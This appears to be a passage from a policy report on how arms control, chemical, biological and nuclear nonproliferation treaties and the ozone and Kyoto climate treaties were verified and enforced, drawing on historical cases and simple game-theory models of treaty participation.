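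On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement contained no steps towards limits. Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before it negotiates. But Trump said the same morning that China would stop building weapons if the United States gave up 2,000, so Beijing may not have dropped that demand.

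### Do such treaties need good relations?

In *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, Egel and Vaynman (2021) argue, contrary to the common view, that rivals can limit their weapons even when relations are poor. Their main example is the INF Treaty, which they say the superpowers negotiated amid high tension. They class SALT I, the 2002 Moscow Treaty (a brief American-Russian agreement on warhead numbers) and some confidence-building measures between India and Pakistan as agreements made in calmer times. In their view, a government must believe that its rival also gains from a deal, but need not trust it.

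The INF Treaty is better evidence that rivals can start talks in bad times than that they can finish them. The talks opened in 1981 and collapsed in 1983, when new American missiles arrived in Europe. The treaty came after Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power in Moscow and met Reagan twice. SALT I was less a product of friendship than it seems. Nixon signed it in Moscow 18 days after ordering the mining of North Vietnamese harbours that Soviet ships were using.

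Egel and Vaynman offer cases rather than a count, and they do not list the times when bad relations prevented an agreement. Still, one clear case is enough to show that good relations are not strictly necessary. Good relations are not sufficient either. The three leaders in Shenzhen were cordial, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin admitted their declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply.

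Good relations may matter more for keeping inspections going than for keeping arsenals within agreed limits. When relations collapsed over the war in Ukraine, Russia shut out the inspectors but said it would keep to the warhead limit, and as far as American intelligence could tell, it roughly did. This fits Coe and Vaynman's theory that states fear what inspectors might learn, since those secrets are more useful to an enemy that may soon act on them.

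### Does one violation destroy them?

The ABM Treaty survived the Krasnoyarsk radar, and the two sides signed the INF Treaty while the radar was still standing. Egel and Vaynman also cite Soviet breaches of the 1979 SALT II agreement. The Soviet Union tested a new missile, the SS-25, and encrypted test data that it should have left readable. They say neither set of violations ended the agreement it breached. That is too generous for SALT II, which the Senate never approved. Both sides said they would respect it anyway, but Reagan cited Soviet cheating when he stopped doing so in 1986.

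A treaty can also be worth keeping after a breach because of the information it provides. The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The United States had complained about Russian compliance since at least 2010, but according to Egel and Vaynman, the flights gave it important information about Russian activity in Ukraine in 2014. Pictures from these flights are easy to share with allies, whereas sharing spy satellite images may reveal what the satellite can do. The United States left the treaty in 2020, citing Russian violations.

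Violations contributed to the end of SALT II, the INF Treaty and American membership of Open Skies, but only after years of complaint. The Washington and ABM treaties ended because a member wanted weapons that they banned. The Krasnoyarsk radar and the 9M729 missile suggest that a violation is more likely to be corrected when it is easy to detect and undo, and when both sides still want arms control. The radar was unfinished, easy to watch and easy to demolish, and Gorbachev wanted the next treaty badly enough to admit the breach. Russia had already deployed the 9M729 and denied that it broke any rule, and by 2018 the American government had its own reasons for wanting to leave the INF Treaty.

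### Do states limit only what they no longer want?

A sceptic can explain most of this record without giving treaties any credit. Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary, told the Senate that the Moscow Treaty needed no detailed verification because "it simply codifies unilateral announced intentions and reductions". The treaty had no agreed definition of the warheads it limited, and its ceiling applied on a single day, 31 December 2012. Woolf writes that most analysts expected Russia's forces to shrink with or without New START, because its old missiles were wearing out. SALT I did not limit multiple warheads, which both sides were keen to build. Japan gave notice and withdrew from its treaty to build bigger battleships, and the United States did the same to build missile defences.

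This reading fits the Moscow Treaty well and New START partly. It fits less well where a state wanted a weapon but wanted even more to keep its rival from having one. In 1922, the naval powers were building battleships that they would have finished if their rivals had kept building. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union gave up the SS-20, a modern missile that had entered service only in the 1970s, and destroyed more than twice as many missiles overall as the United States did. In return, the United States gave up its Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which could have struck targets in the western Soviet Union within minutes.

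## How have weapons bans among many states been checked and enforced?

When the Soviet Union broke a missile treaty, the United States could threaten to build more missiles. This kind of threat works less well in a ban with nearly two hundred members, because a country that answers a cheater by making nerve gas also breaks its promise to everyone else. Three treaties have tried to give members another way to respond, and they allow very different amounts of checking.

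| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force since** | 1975 | 1997 | 1970 |
| **Who may have the weapon** | Nobody | Nobody | The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China |
| **Who inspects** | Nobody | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
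| **Routine inspections** | None | Weapons sites and chemical plants | Declared nuclear sites |
| **Checks elsewhere** | Only an investigation by the Security Council | Challenge inspections of any site | Special inspections, and wider access where a country has agreed to it |

A serious breach of any of the three can go to the UN Security Council. Its five permanent members, each with a veto, are the five countries that the NPT allows to keep nuclear weapons.

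### A ban on germ weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, forbids members to develop, make or keep germs and toxins for hostile purposes. It allows them to work with the same organisms for medicine and defence. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the accused state may hold a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention at once and then expanded its weapons programme. It set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that did much of the secret work. By the late 1980s the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people, perhaps as many as 60,000, and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

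In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. American satellites could photograph the plant but could not show what it was for. Outsiders learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain.

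Britain and the United States complained to Gorbachev in private about the Soviet biological weapons programme, partly because a public dispute might have ruined their other dealings with him. Their experts visited four sites in January 1991, where their hosts were often evasive. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and ordered it to stop. Foreign inspectors never got into the main military laboratories, and the United States still accuses Russia of having an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

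In the 1990s, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the visits would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching a determined cheat, who could do the forbidden work in an undeclared laboratory. Supporters replied that a cheat would at least have to keep up a false account in front of foreign experts, which would create more chances for someone to make a mistake or reveal the secret.

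Inspectors can't verify a ban on biological weapons by counting germs, because a tiny sample can grow into a large stock. But Russia has revived its old proposals for lists and quantities. Littlewood and Lentzos (2024), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, say such accounting will not work because the treaty bans a purpose, not a particular substance or amount. They describe China, Iran and Russia as the main advocates of a single legally binding agreement, while the United States, Britain and the European Union have preferred smaller steps. In November 2024 the United States and six other countries proposed a new organisation that could, among other things, visit the laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs.

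A Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) working group has been discussing these issues since 2023. By the end of its August 2026 session, members had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of a draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The talks are further from verification than this figure suggests, since much of the verification text only lists topics for another working group to discuss, and the United States has questioned wording about "legally binding" measures. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) adds that members remain divided over how far a country may restrict exports of biological materials and technology.

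The group works by consensus, so one country can block the whole report. CBW Events reported that Russia had already stopped a plan for a special conference in 2025 by reading the group's mandate differently from the plan's supporters. The last session is due on 7–11 December 2026 and a review conference will consider the results in 2027, so inspections are years away even if everything goes well.

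### Chemical weapons and the unused inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. Each must declare any chemical weapons it has, destroy them while OPCW inspectors watch, and declare civilian plants that make or use certain chemicals. The inspectors then visit a selection of these plants, about 240 a year before the pandemic. At that rate, they would visit each of the roughly 5,000 plants about once every twenty years on average, though they visit plants with the most dangerous chemicals more often.

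A member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the accused member cannot refuse. The OPCW's 41-member council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours, so no single country has a veto. The host may still cover sensitive equipment and can wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country before letting them inside the site's perimeter.

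No member is known to have asked for such an inspection. The accuser might have to reveal how it learned about the site, and the host could use those four and a half days to clean up. A visit that found nothing would then make a guilty country look innocent. The accused could also demand an inspection in return.

The treaty's record on destruction is much better. Inspectors have verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, both years late. A British defence official quoted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *International Experts Convene In London To Tackle Evolving Chemical Weapons Threats* called this work "one of the great success stories of international arms control". In the same speech he accused Russia of continuing to use chemical weapons. Russia denies this, but the accusation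 points to a limit of the inspections, which can certify only the stocks a country admits to having.

### Syria

In August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States threatened to bomb Syria, then agreed with Russia on a plan under which Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. The last of them had left the country by the summer of 2014, in the middle of a civil war. A threat of force, combined with an agreement between two great powers, had prevented President Assad from using those chemicals.

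But Syria had not declared everything. From 2014 its forces dropped chlorine, a common industrial chemical that the convention bans as a weapon, and in April 2017 a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun. Investigators from the OPCW and the United Nations, mandated by the Security Council, held the Syrian government responsible for that attack and three chlorine attacks, and the Islamic State group responsible for two attacks with mustard agent. Syria and Russia rejected the findings against the government.

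The UN Security Council resolved in 2013 to impose measures if Syria broke its promises on chemical weapons, but each measure needed a new vote. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions. Later that year Russia vetoed renewing the investigators' mandate.

Other governments then acted without the Council. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation name those responsible for attacks in Syria, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base in 2017 and, with Britain and France, struck other sites in 2018, both times without the Council's permission. Reports of chemical attacks became much rarer after 2018, but by then Assad was winning the war and had less need for chemical weapons, so it is hard to say how much the strikes helped.

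Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors in. The OPCW has since said that more than 100 sites may have been part of his chemical weapons programme, several times the number he declared.

### How nuclear inspectors count

Natural uranium is mostly uranium-238, with about 0.7% uranium-235. Enrichment plants raise the uranium-235 share to 3–5% for most power stations and to about 90% for a bomb. Plutonium, the other main bomb material, forms in reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant can separate it from the spent fuel.

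Nobody can copy uranium or grow it in a tank, so inspectors can audit it rather like money in a bank. (This is one difficulty for proposals to model an AI inspectorate on the IAEA, since developers can copy model weights.) The calculation, called material accounting, is

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg, it should have 520 kg left. If inspectors find 512 kg, 8 kg is unaccounted for. Someone may have stolen it, or the scales may be slightly wrong.

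The IAEA judges such gaps by the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that could be enough for a country to make a bomb. Its timeliness goals set how soon inspectors should detect that this much is missing, and roughly match the time a country would need to turn each material into a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Separated plutonium** | 8 kg | 1 month |
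| **Plutonium in spent fuel** | 8 kg | 3 months |
| **Uranium enriched to 20% or more** | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| **Uranium enriched to less than 20%** | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

These are goals for planning inspections, and some critics think a skilled designer would need less material. They are also hard to meet at big plants. If a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA therefore adds seals, cameras and frequent partial counts, so a thief would have to get past several systems at once.

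Auditing what a country has declared does not reveal plants it has kept secret. After inspectors discovered in 1991 how much Iraq had hidden, the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol in 1997. Countries that accept it have to declare much more, including uranium mines and factories for enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site, and can wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material. More than 140 countries have the protocol in force, but it is voluntary, and North Korea never accepted it.

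### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but didn't let inspectors in until 1992. It said it had separated plutonium only once, producing less than 100 grams, but the inspectors' samples showed that it had done so several times. The IAEA asked to visit two sites where it suspected North Korea kept waste from the undeclared work, and in March 1993 North Korea gave three months' notice that it would leave the treaty.

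In 1993 North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty a day before it took effect. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, it froze its plutonium plants, with inspectors watching, in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted eight years and collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

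The material accounting worked very well here, since it exposed a false declaration from tiny samples. The Security Council did little when North Korea left, but after the 2006 nuclear test it imposed sanctions, with Russia and China voting in favor, and tightened them repeatedly until 2017. By then North Korea had nuclear weapons, and it kept building more. In March 2024 Russia, by then a buyer of North Korean arms, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

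### Iran and the return of sanctions

The 2015 agreement with Iran limited the country to 300 kg of uranium enriched to no more than 3.67%. American officials estimated that under the agreement Iran would need about a year to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months. The United States left in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although the IAEA had found that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and was enriching to 60% by 2021.

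The "snapback" clause described earlier, which automatically restores UN sanctions, was meant to get round the veto. After Britain, France and Germany used it, the sanctions on Iran returned on 27 September 2025. They freeze Iranian assets abroad and halt arms deals, according to The Times of Israel's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026).

Russia and China call the procedure invalid. They argue that the European governments had not kept their side of the agreement and that the underlying resolution and the old sanctions expired on 18 October 2025. The committee that should oversee the sanctions has been unable to meet because the Council cannot agree on a chair, according to Tehran Times' *End of the ‘unipolar order’*. On 17 September 2026 the two countries vetoed an extension for the committee's panel of experts, although 11 of the Council's 15 members voted in favour.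 France may help set up a monitoring group outside the UN, as other governments did for North Korea, according to enikos.gr's *«Μπλόκο» Ρωσίας και Κίνας σε ψήφισμα των ΗΠΑ για έλεγχο κυρώσεων*.

Russia and China could not block the sanctions, but they could refuse to apply them, as critics of the Baruch Plan would have expected. Snapback still gave countries that wanted to enforce the sanctions a legal basis for doing so.

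### When governments turn to force

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, mainly because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined in. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating.

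They also ended most of the inspections, which until then had taken place almost daily. Iran suspended cooperation later that month, citing the attacks and the IAEA's failure to condemn them, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The IAEA estimates that just before the war Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or a little over ten significant quantities, though Iran would have to enrich it further for a typical weapon. The IAEA's timeliness goal for such material is one month, but by November 2026 inspectors had been unable to check the stockpile for 17 months.

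Inspectors have also been unable to check a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025 and inspectors were due there the next day, but the bombing began first. According to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), they still don't know exactly where the plant is. *Iran* also makes the fair point that being unable to check is not evidence of cheating.

The United States and Israel started a second war against Iran on 28 February 2026. The heaviest fighting wound down in April, but the two sides had still not reached a settlement by mid-November. In September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. In Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, called the move "an exercise in futility" because Russia and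 China could block any action. In the quarter before the board's November meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

Supporters of the strikes on Iran can point out that it was a short step from weapons-grade uranium, that years of talks and sanctions had not stopped it, and that damaged plants cannot enrich anything. Critics can point out that before the strikes inspectors knew how much uranium Iran had, and now they do not. Whether the strikes delayed an Iranian bomb depends on how much of the uranium survived, whether Iran can reach it, and whether it has enrichment equipment elsewhere. Inspectors would normally find this out.

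Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as a cover for attack. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* notes that military action has twice followed IAEA findings. Other governments deciding how much to show inspectors may conclude that the findings caused the attacks, though the sequence does not prove it. The same report mentions an American reward of $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. Iran says the reward could tempt inspectors to spy, which is a reasonable worry given the CIA's use of inspections in Iraq.

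### What the veto protects

The veto mattered most in Syria, where investigators identified who was responsible and Russia blocked the response. But detecting a violation can fail to stop it even without a veto. The Security Council eventually agreed on severe sanctions against North Korea, but they failed because the country was willing to bear them and, in later years, its neighbours were less willing to enforce them.

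A permanent member of the Security Council is even less likely to be punished for breaking a ban. The Soviet Union ran the largest known illegal weapons programme under any of these treaties but faced only private complaints and awkward visits, while Iraq, Syria and Iran faced sanctions or bombing. Russia is the only country that has used the biological convention's complaint procedure. In 2022 it accused the United States and Ukraine of weapons work. The Council rejected its case, but the United States could have vetoed an investigation even if most members had found the case convincing.

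### Did the bans slow the spread of weapons?

Defenders of these treaties argue that judging them by their famous failures overlooks the weapons that countries never built. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today: the five that the NPT allows to have them; India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty; and North Korea, which left it. South Africa dismantled its six bombs, joined the treaty in 1991 and let the IAEA check its account of what it had done.

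Inspections probably helped by slowing secret programmes and reassuring neighbours who might otherwise have started their own. But countries that did not want nuclear weapons were also the most willing to join the treaty, an objection Downs and colleagues raise against treaties in general. American protection and pressure also kept allies such as South Korea and Taiwan from taking their programmes further. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for how inclined countries already were to seek nuclear weapons, and still found treaty members less likely to pursue them. This is useful evidence, though no statistical method can fully separate the treaty's effect from the reasons countries joined.

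The evidence on chemical weapons is more direct, because inspectors watched the stockpiles being destroyed. The Chemical Weapons Convention was only partly responsible for this, since the United States and the Soviet Union, which owned nearly all the declared weapons, had already agreed in 1990 to destroy most of them. The convention brought in other owners, such as India and Albania, and gave outsiders a way to confirm the destruction.

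The case for the biological convention is the weakest. CBW Events credits it with a major part in keeping germ weapons from spreading as widely as many people feared. That may be right, because the treaty made such weapons shameful and gave governments a reason to close their programmes. But the United States had renounced its germ weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, partly because its leaders saw little military use for them. Nobody can be sure how few programmes exist today, because the convention has no inspectors.

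## Why did the ozone treaty hold when the Kyoto Protocol did not?

A country that secretly makes weapons usually wants an advantage over a rival, while one that stays out of a pollution treaty usually just wants others to pay for the clean-up. Two treaties tried to overcome this free riding. The Montreal Protocol (1987) ended nearly all production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. These gases destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The Kyoto Protocol (1997) limited greenhouse gases, but the United States never ratified it, Canada left, and world emissions kept rising.

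### How many countries would join?

No court can compel countries to join a pollution treaty or stay in it, so they will do so only if it is in their interest. Barrett (1994) modelled such treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* and concluded that they can do little when many countries share the problem.

A simple version has ten identical countries. Each unit of pollution a country cuts is worth 1 to every country, and cutting *q* units costs that country *q*²/2. A country acting alone stops at one unit, because the next would cost it more than the 1 it would gain. If all ten do this, each gets 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. If they act as a group, each unit is worth 10 to the group, so each country cuts ten units and gets 100 − 50 = 50.

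If one country leaves the agreement, the other nine count only the benefits to their group, so they cut nine units each, and the country that left cuts one. Total cuts fall from 100 to 82, but the country that left pays only 0.5, for a net benefit of 81.5.

| Members | Total cut | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that left would get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 12 | 10 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
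| **3** | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 11.5 |
| **4** | 22 | 14 | 21.5 | 15.5 |
| **10** | 100 | 50 | – | 81.5 |

The largest stable group has three members, who are indifferent between staying and leaving. In a group of *k* members, a country that leaves saves (*k*² − 1)/2 in costs and loses 2(*k* − 1) in benefits. These amounts are equal at three members, and the saving is larger than the loss in any bigger group. Neither amount depends on the total number of countries, so the limit would still be three in a world of 200.

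Real treaties are much larger than the model predicts. Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* puts the average environmental agreement at 25 members. Either these treaties require little of their members, as Downs and colleagues would suspect, or the model leaves something out.

*Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements* (Finus, 2008) sets out the usual assumptions. There is one treaty, open to every country, and countries decide once, at the same time, whether to join. Members choose the cuts that are best for the group and always carry them out, so the model leaves out cheating.

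The result depends most on what the remaining members do when one leaves. In the example, they carry on and cut slightly less. If the whole treaty would collapse, a member thinking of leaving would expect 9.5 rather than 50 and would stay. But the other nine get 41.5 each by carrying on, so their threat to abandon the treaty is hard to believe. The threat of a permanent arms race is hard to believe for the same reason.

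Harstad found that patience does not help countries cooperate, because a country that cares more about the future also gains more from free riding in the future. In his model, the limit of three countries still held when they could renew their treaty and agree on investments in clean technology as well as on emissions. When the treaty covered only emissions, much larger groups became possible, sometimes including every country. If a country stayed out, the others might sign only a short agreement while they waited for it to join. They would then invest little in clean technology, since a country with more of it can expect pressure to cut emissions further at the next talks. The prospect of this drop in investment could keep the country in the treaty.

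*Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews other attempts to enlarge the group. Models with unequal countries can produce large treaties, but most of the members contribute little. In the paper's own model, charging a country for leaving can make a larger group stable.

Whether a treaty holds also depends on the costs of cutting emissions. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, found that three countries are too many to cooperate on some problems, while even 200 are few enough on others. Suppose ten countries can each cut one unit or nothing. If the unit costs 2.5, a group of three is stable, because if one leaves, the other two no longer find cutting worthwhile. If it costs 9.5, all ten can hold together for the same reason, but each gains only 0.5. If it costs less than 1, every country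 cuts without a treaty.

### What Montreal did to the payoffs

The Montreal Protocol bans trade with non-members in the chemicals it controls and in products containing them. In the ten-country example, suppose such a ban lowers a country's payoff by 5 for each trading partner it loses, whether the country is inside the treaty or outside. A lone outsider's payoff falls by 45, from 81.5 to 36.5, so it would rather join and get 50. But when only five others have joined, a country does better by staying out, where it gets 4.5, than by joining, where it gets 2. Joining becomes the better choice when six others have joined, with a payoff of 12.5 compared with 9.5 for staying out.

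A trade ban can therefore turn free riding into an assurance game with a tipping point, beyond which the remaining countries do better by joining. Negotiators can get past this point by having the treaty take effect only once enough countries have joined. The Montreal Protocol needed ratification by at least 11 countries that together used at least two-thirds of the controlled chemicals. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, think this minimum was meant to get the treaty past the tipping point.

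The members also have to be willing to carry out the ban, even though in the example each of them loses 5 for every country they exclude. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) argues that the threat was credible because of leakage. Without a ban, factories outside the treaty could have made the CFCs that members had stopped making and sold them to members. The ban would have protected both the members' industries and the effect of their cuts. They never had to use it, because nearly every country joined.

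Payments were the second inducement. In the example, the nine other countries could each pay a would-be deserter 3.5 to make up the 31.5 it gives up by staying. They would still benefit, since each would lose 8.5 if it left. But if all ten countries are identical, all ten can demand payment, leaving none to provide it. Payments work better when some countries want a treaty much more than others, as rich countries did in the 1980s. From 1990 they paid developing countries' compliance costs through a Multilateral Fund, which had received $2.27 billion by July 2007. Developing countries also had more time to make the same final cuts.

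Kyoto let rich countries buy credits for emission cuts in poorer ones, but buyers paid the market price of a credit, which could far exceed the cost of the cut. For one group of industrial gases, Barrett cites an estimate that credits cost €4.6 billion more than the roughly €100 million needed to make the cuts. Some factories could earn almost twice as much from destroying a waste gas as from selling the refrigerant they made, so they had a reason to produce more of both.

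Under the majority rule described earlier, a reluctant member had to accept tighter limits or leave the treaty and face the trade ban. In practice, members have agreed on these adjustments by consensus, but a country that refuses knows the others could outvote it. Members had adjusted or amended the treaty seven times by 1998.

Cheap substitutes helped the ozone treaty hold. Substitutes matter more when they make a complete switch worthwhile for one country acting alone than when they only make each cut cheaper. If every cut in the first example cost half as much, countries would cut twice as much, but the largest stable group would still have three members. The US Environmental Protection Agency calculated in the 1980s that the United States would gain from giving up CFCs even if no other country did, mainly because fewer Americans would die of skin cancer. The companies that made CFCs were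 also well placed to make the replacements, and the treaty created a market for them.

Barrett calls the trade ban the main incentive to join and comply. The best statistical evidence comes from Wagner's *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (2016), which uses ratification dates to estimate whether one government's decision speeds up or delays others'. According to Barrett and Dannenberg, Wagner found that early members led others to join because of the trade ban. But ratification dates are better evidence that governments followed one another than of why they did.

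The cases of China and India suggest that money mattered. Both had large home markets and could make their own CFCs, so a trade ban threatened them less. They stayed out until governments agreed on the fund in 1990, then China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund was probably the main reason these two joined, while countries that depended on trade probably joined mainly because of the ban. Neither measure would have worked as well without substitutes for CFCs, since a country with no other way to run its refrigerators might have accepted the trade ban rather than stop using CFCs.

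### The return of CFC-11

Manufacturers used CFC-11, one of the main ozone-destroying gases, to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol required production to end worldwide by 2010. The gas lasts for decades in the air, so its concentration should then have fallen steadily as old foam leaked less and less.

In 2018 American government scientists reported that the fall in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by half after 2012 because someone was releasing more of it. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* gives the global increase in emissions as 11,000 to 17,000 tonnes a year. Also in 2018, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, investigated China's foam makers and reported that many were using the gas illegally.

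Most of the older measuring stations stood in remote places where the air is well mixed, which made them ideal for tracking the world average but poor for finding a factory. Two stations closer to industry, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, picked up plumes of polluted air. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) combined these measurements with weather records and computer models to trace the plumes to their source. It estimated that eastern China released 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces.

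The margin of error was 3,000 tonnes either way, and this was only one standard deviation, so the true increase could plausibly have been well outside the range of 4,000 to 10,000 tonnes. There was little doubt that emissions had risen, but the models could not identify individual factories. *Eastern China pinpointed as source of rogue ozone-depleting emissions*, from the Australian research agency CSIRO, attributed 40 to 60% of the global increase to the two provinces. The rest could have come from places the stations could not observe.

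Chinese authorities found and closed some illegal production sites, according to The Conversation (2019). Measurements published in 2021 showed that global emissions fell by about a quarter between 2018 and 2019, and emissions from eastern China had returned to roughly their level before the rise. The timing suggests that exposure and the crackdown worked, though outsiders could not tell how much each contributed. No member imposed a trade penalty on China. The government had little reason to protect the foam makers, who were breaking Chinese law to save money by using a cheap chemical, so it could end the breach without giving up anything it valued.

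Verification succeeded in this episode, but slowly. Emissions began to rise in about 2013, and scientists took five years to report the rise and another year to trace it. By then manufacturers had sealed more of the gas into new foam, which will leak for decades. A six-year delay would be too long for a treaty meant to prevent breakout, although the ozone layer can recover from it.

The treaty also depended on luck. Its reporting system relies on figures from governments, which did not reveal the illegal production, and scientists had not set up their stations to check compliance with the treaty. If the factories had been in western China, the Gosan station would probably not have detected their emissions. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* shows how uncertain estimates can be even for eastern China. Global emissions of this gas, which also destroys ozone, rose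 by about 3,000 tonnes a year between 2017 and 2020. The estimated change in eastern China ranged from a fall of 2,900 tonnes to a rise of 3,800, so the region might account for all of the increase or none of it.

More stations improve detection. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* used two sites in Zhejiang province that detect emissions from eastern China better than the Gosan station does. Because both sites are in China, other countries would need China's cooperation to use them as a check.

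### Kyoto's penalty

The Kyoto Protocol set targets only for industrialised countries, which were to cut their emissions by an average of about 5% from the 1990 level over 2008–2012. China, India and other developing countries joined but had no limits. Russia's target was to stay at or below its 1990 level. Its emissions had collapsed with its economy and were almost 29% below that level in 2005, so it had a large surplus of permits to sell.

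The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it. In 1997 the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any climate agreement that limited American emissions but not those of developing countries, and President George W. Bush rejected Kyoto in 2001. American officials worried partly about leakage, in which energy-intensive industries move to countries without limits. The treaty could not penalize a country that stayed out. Barrett adds that Canada and Japan then demanded generous credit for carbon absorbed by their forests before they would ratify, so the American refusal also weakened the treaty for those that joined.

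Under the Kyoto Protocol, a member that exceeded its limit had to make up each excess tonne with 1.3 tonnes of extra cuts in the next period. A country with a limit of 100 tonnes a year that emitted 130 would be 150 tonnes over after five years and would have to make up 195 tonnes over the next five. If its limit stayed at 100 tonnes a year, it would have to average 61, less than half its earlier emissions.

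No government had to accept this penalty. As Barrett explains, a country could demand a looser limit for the next period to offset it, or miss the next target too and keep carrying the penalty forward forever. The penalty was also not legally binding, because Article 18 of the treaty required an amendment for that, and governments never adopted one. Japan and Russia later stayed in the treaty but refused targets for 2013–2020, so they had no targets for a penalty to tighten.

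Other members could also bar a cheater from trading permits. But barring a large seller would raise the price for buyers, and barring a large buyer would lower it for sellers, so some members that had kept their promises would have had a reason to oppose the punishment.

Barrett contrasts this with a dispute over American steel tariffs. After the WTO ruled against the tariffs, the European Union prepared to retaliate with tariffs on goods such as Florida citrus fruit. Bush lifted the steel tariffs in December 2003, before the European tariffs took effect. The EU did not need American consent to impose the penalty, and the United States never considered leaving the WTO, because it would have lost too much.

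Canada had promised to bring its emissions to 6% below the 1990 level, but in 2005 they were 30% above that target. The government that ratified the Kyoto Protocol had not adopted policies that would meet the target, and its successor openly gave up on it. In December 2011 Canada gave the required year's notice that it would withdraw. Its withdrawal took effect in December 2012, about two weeks before the end of the commitment period, so it never faced a finding that it had missed the target. The environment minister said staying would have meant spending about 14 billion Canadian dollars on permits.

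A penalty can deter a state only up to the amount it would lose by leaving. If it would lose nothing, raising the penalty from 1.3 tonnes to 3 only gives it a stronger reason to leave. Canada lost some goodwill by leaving Kyoto but kept its trade and the benefit of other countries' cuts. A country that left the Montreal Protocol would have lost access to the controlled chemicals and, if it was poor, money from the fund.

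The countries that stayed in Kyoto to the end all met their targets on paper, nine of them with the help of purchased credits. Some of those credits came from surpluses like Russia's and represented no new cuts. Downs and colleagues warn about this kind of compliance record.

### Was ozone simply the easier problem?

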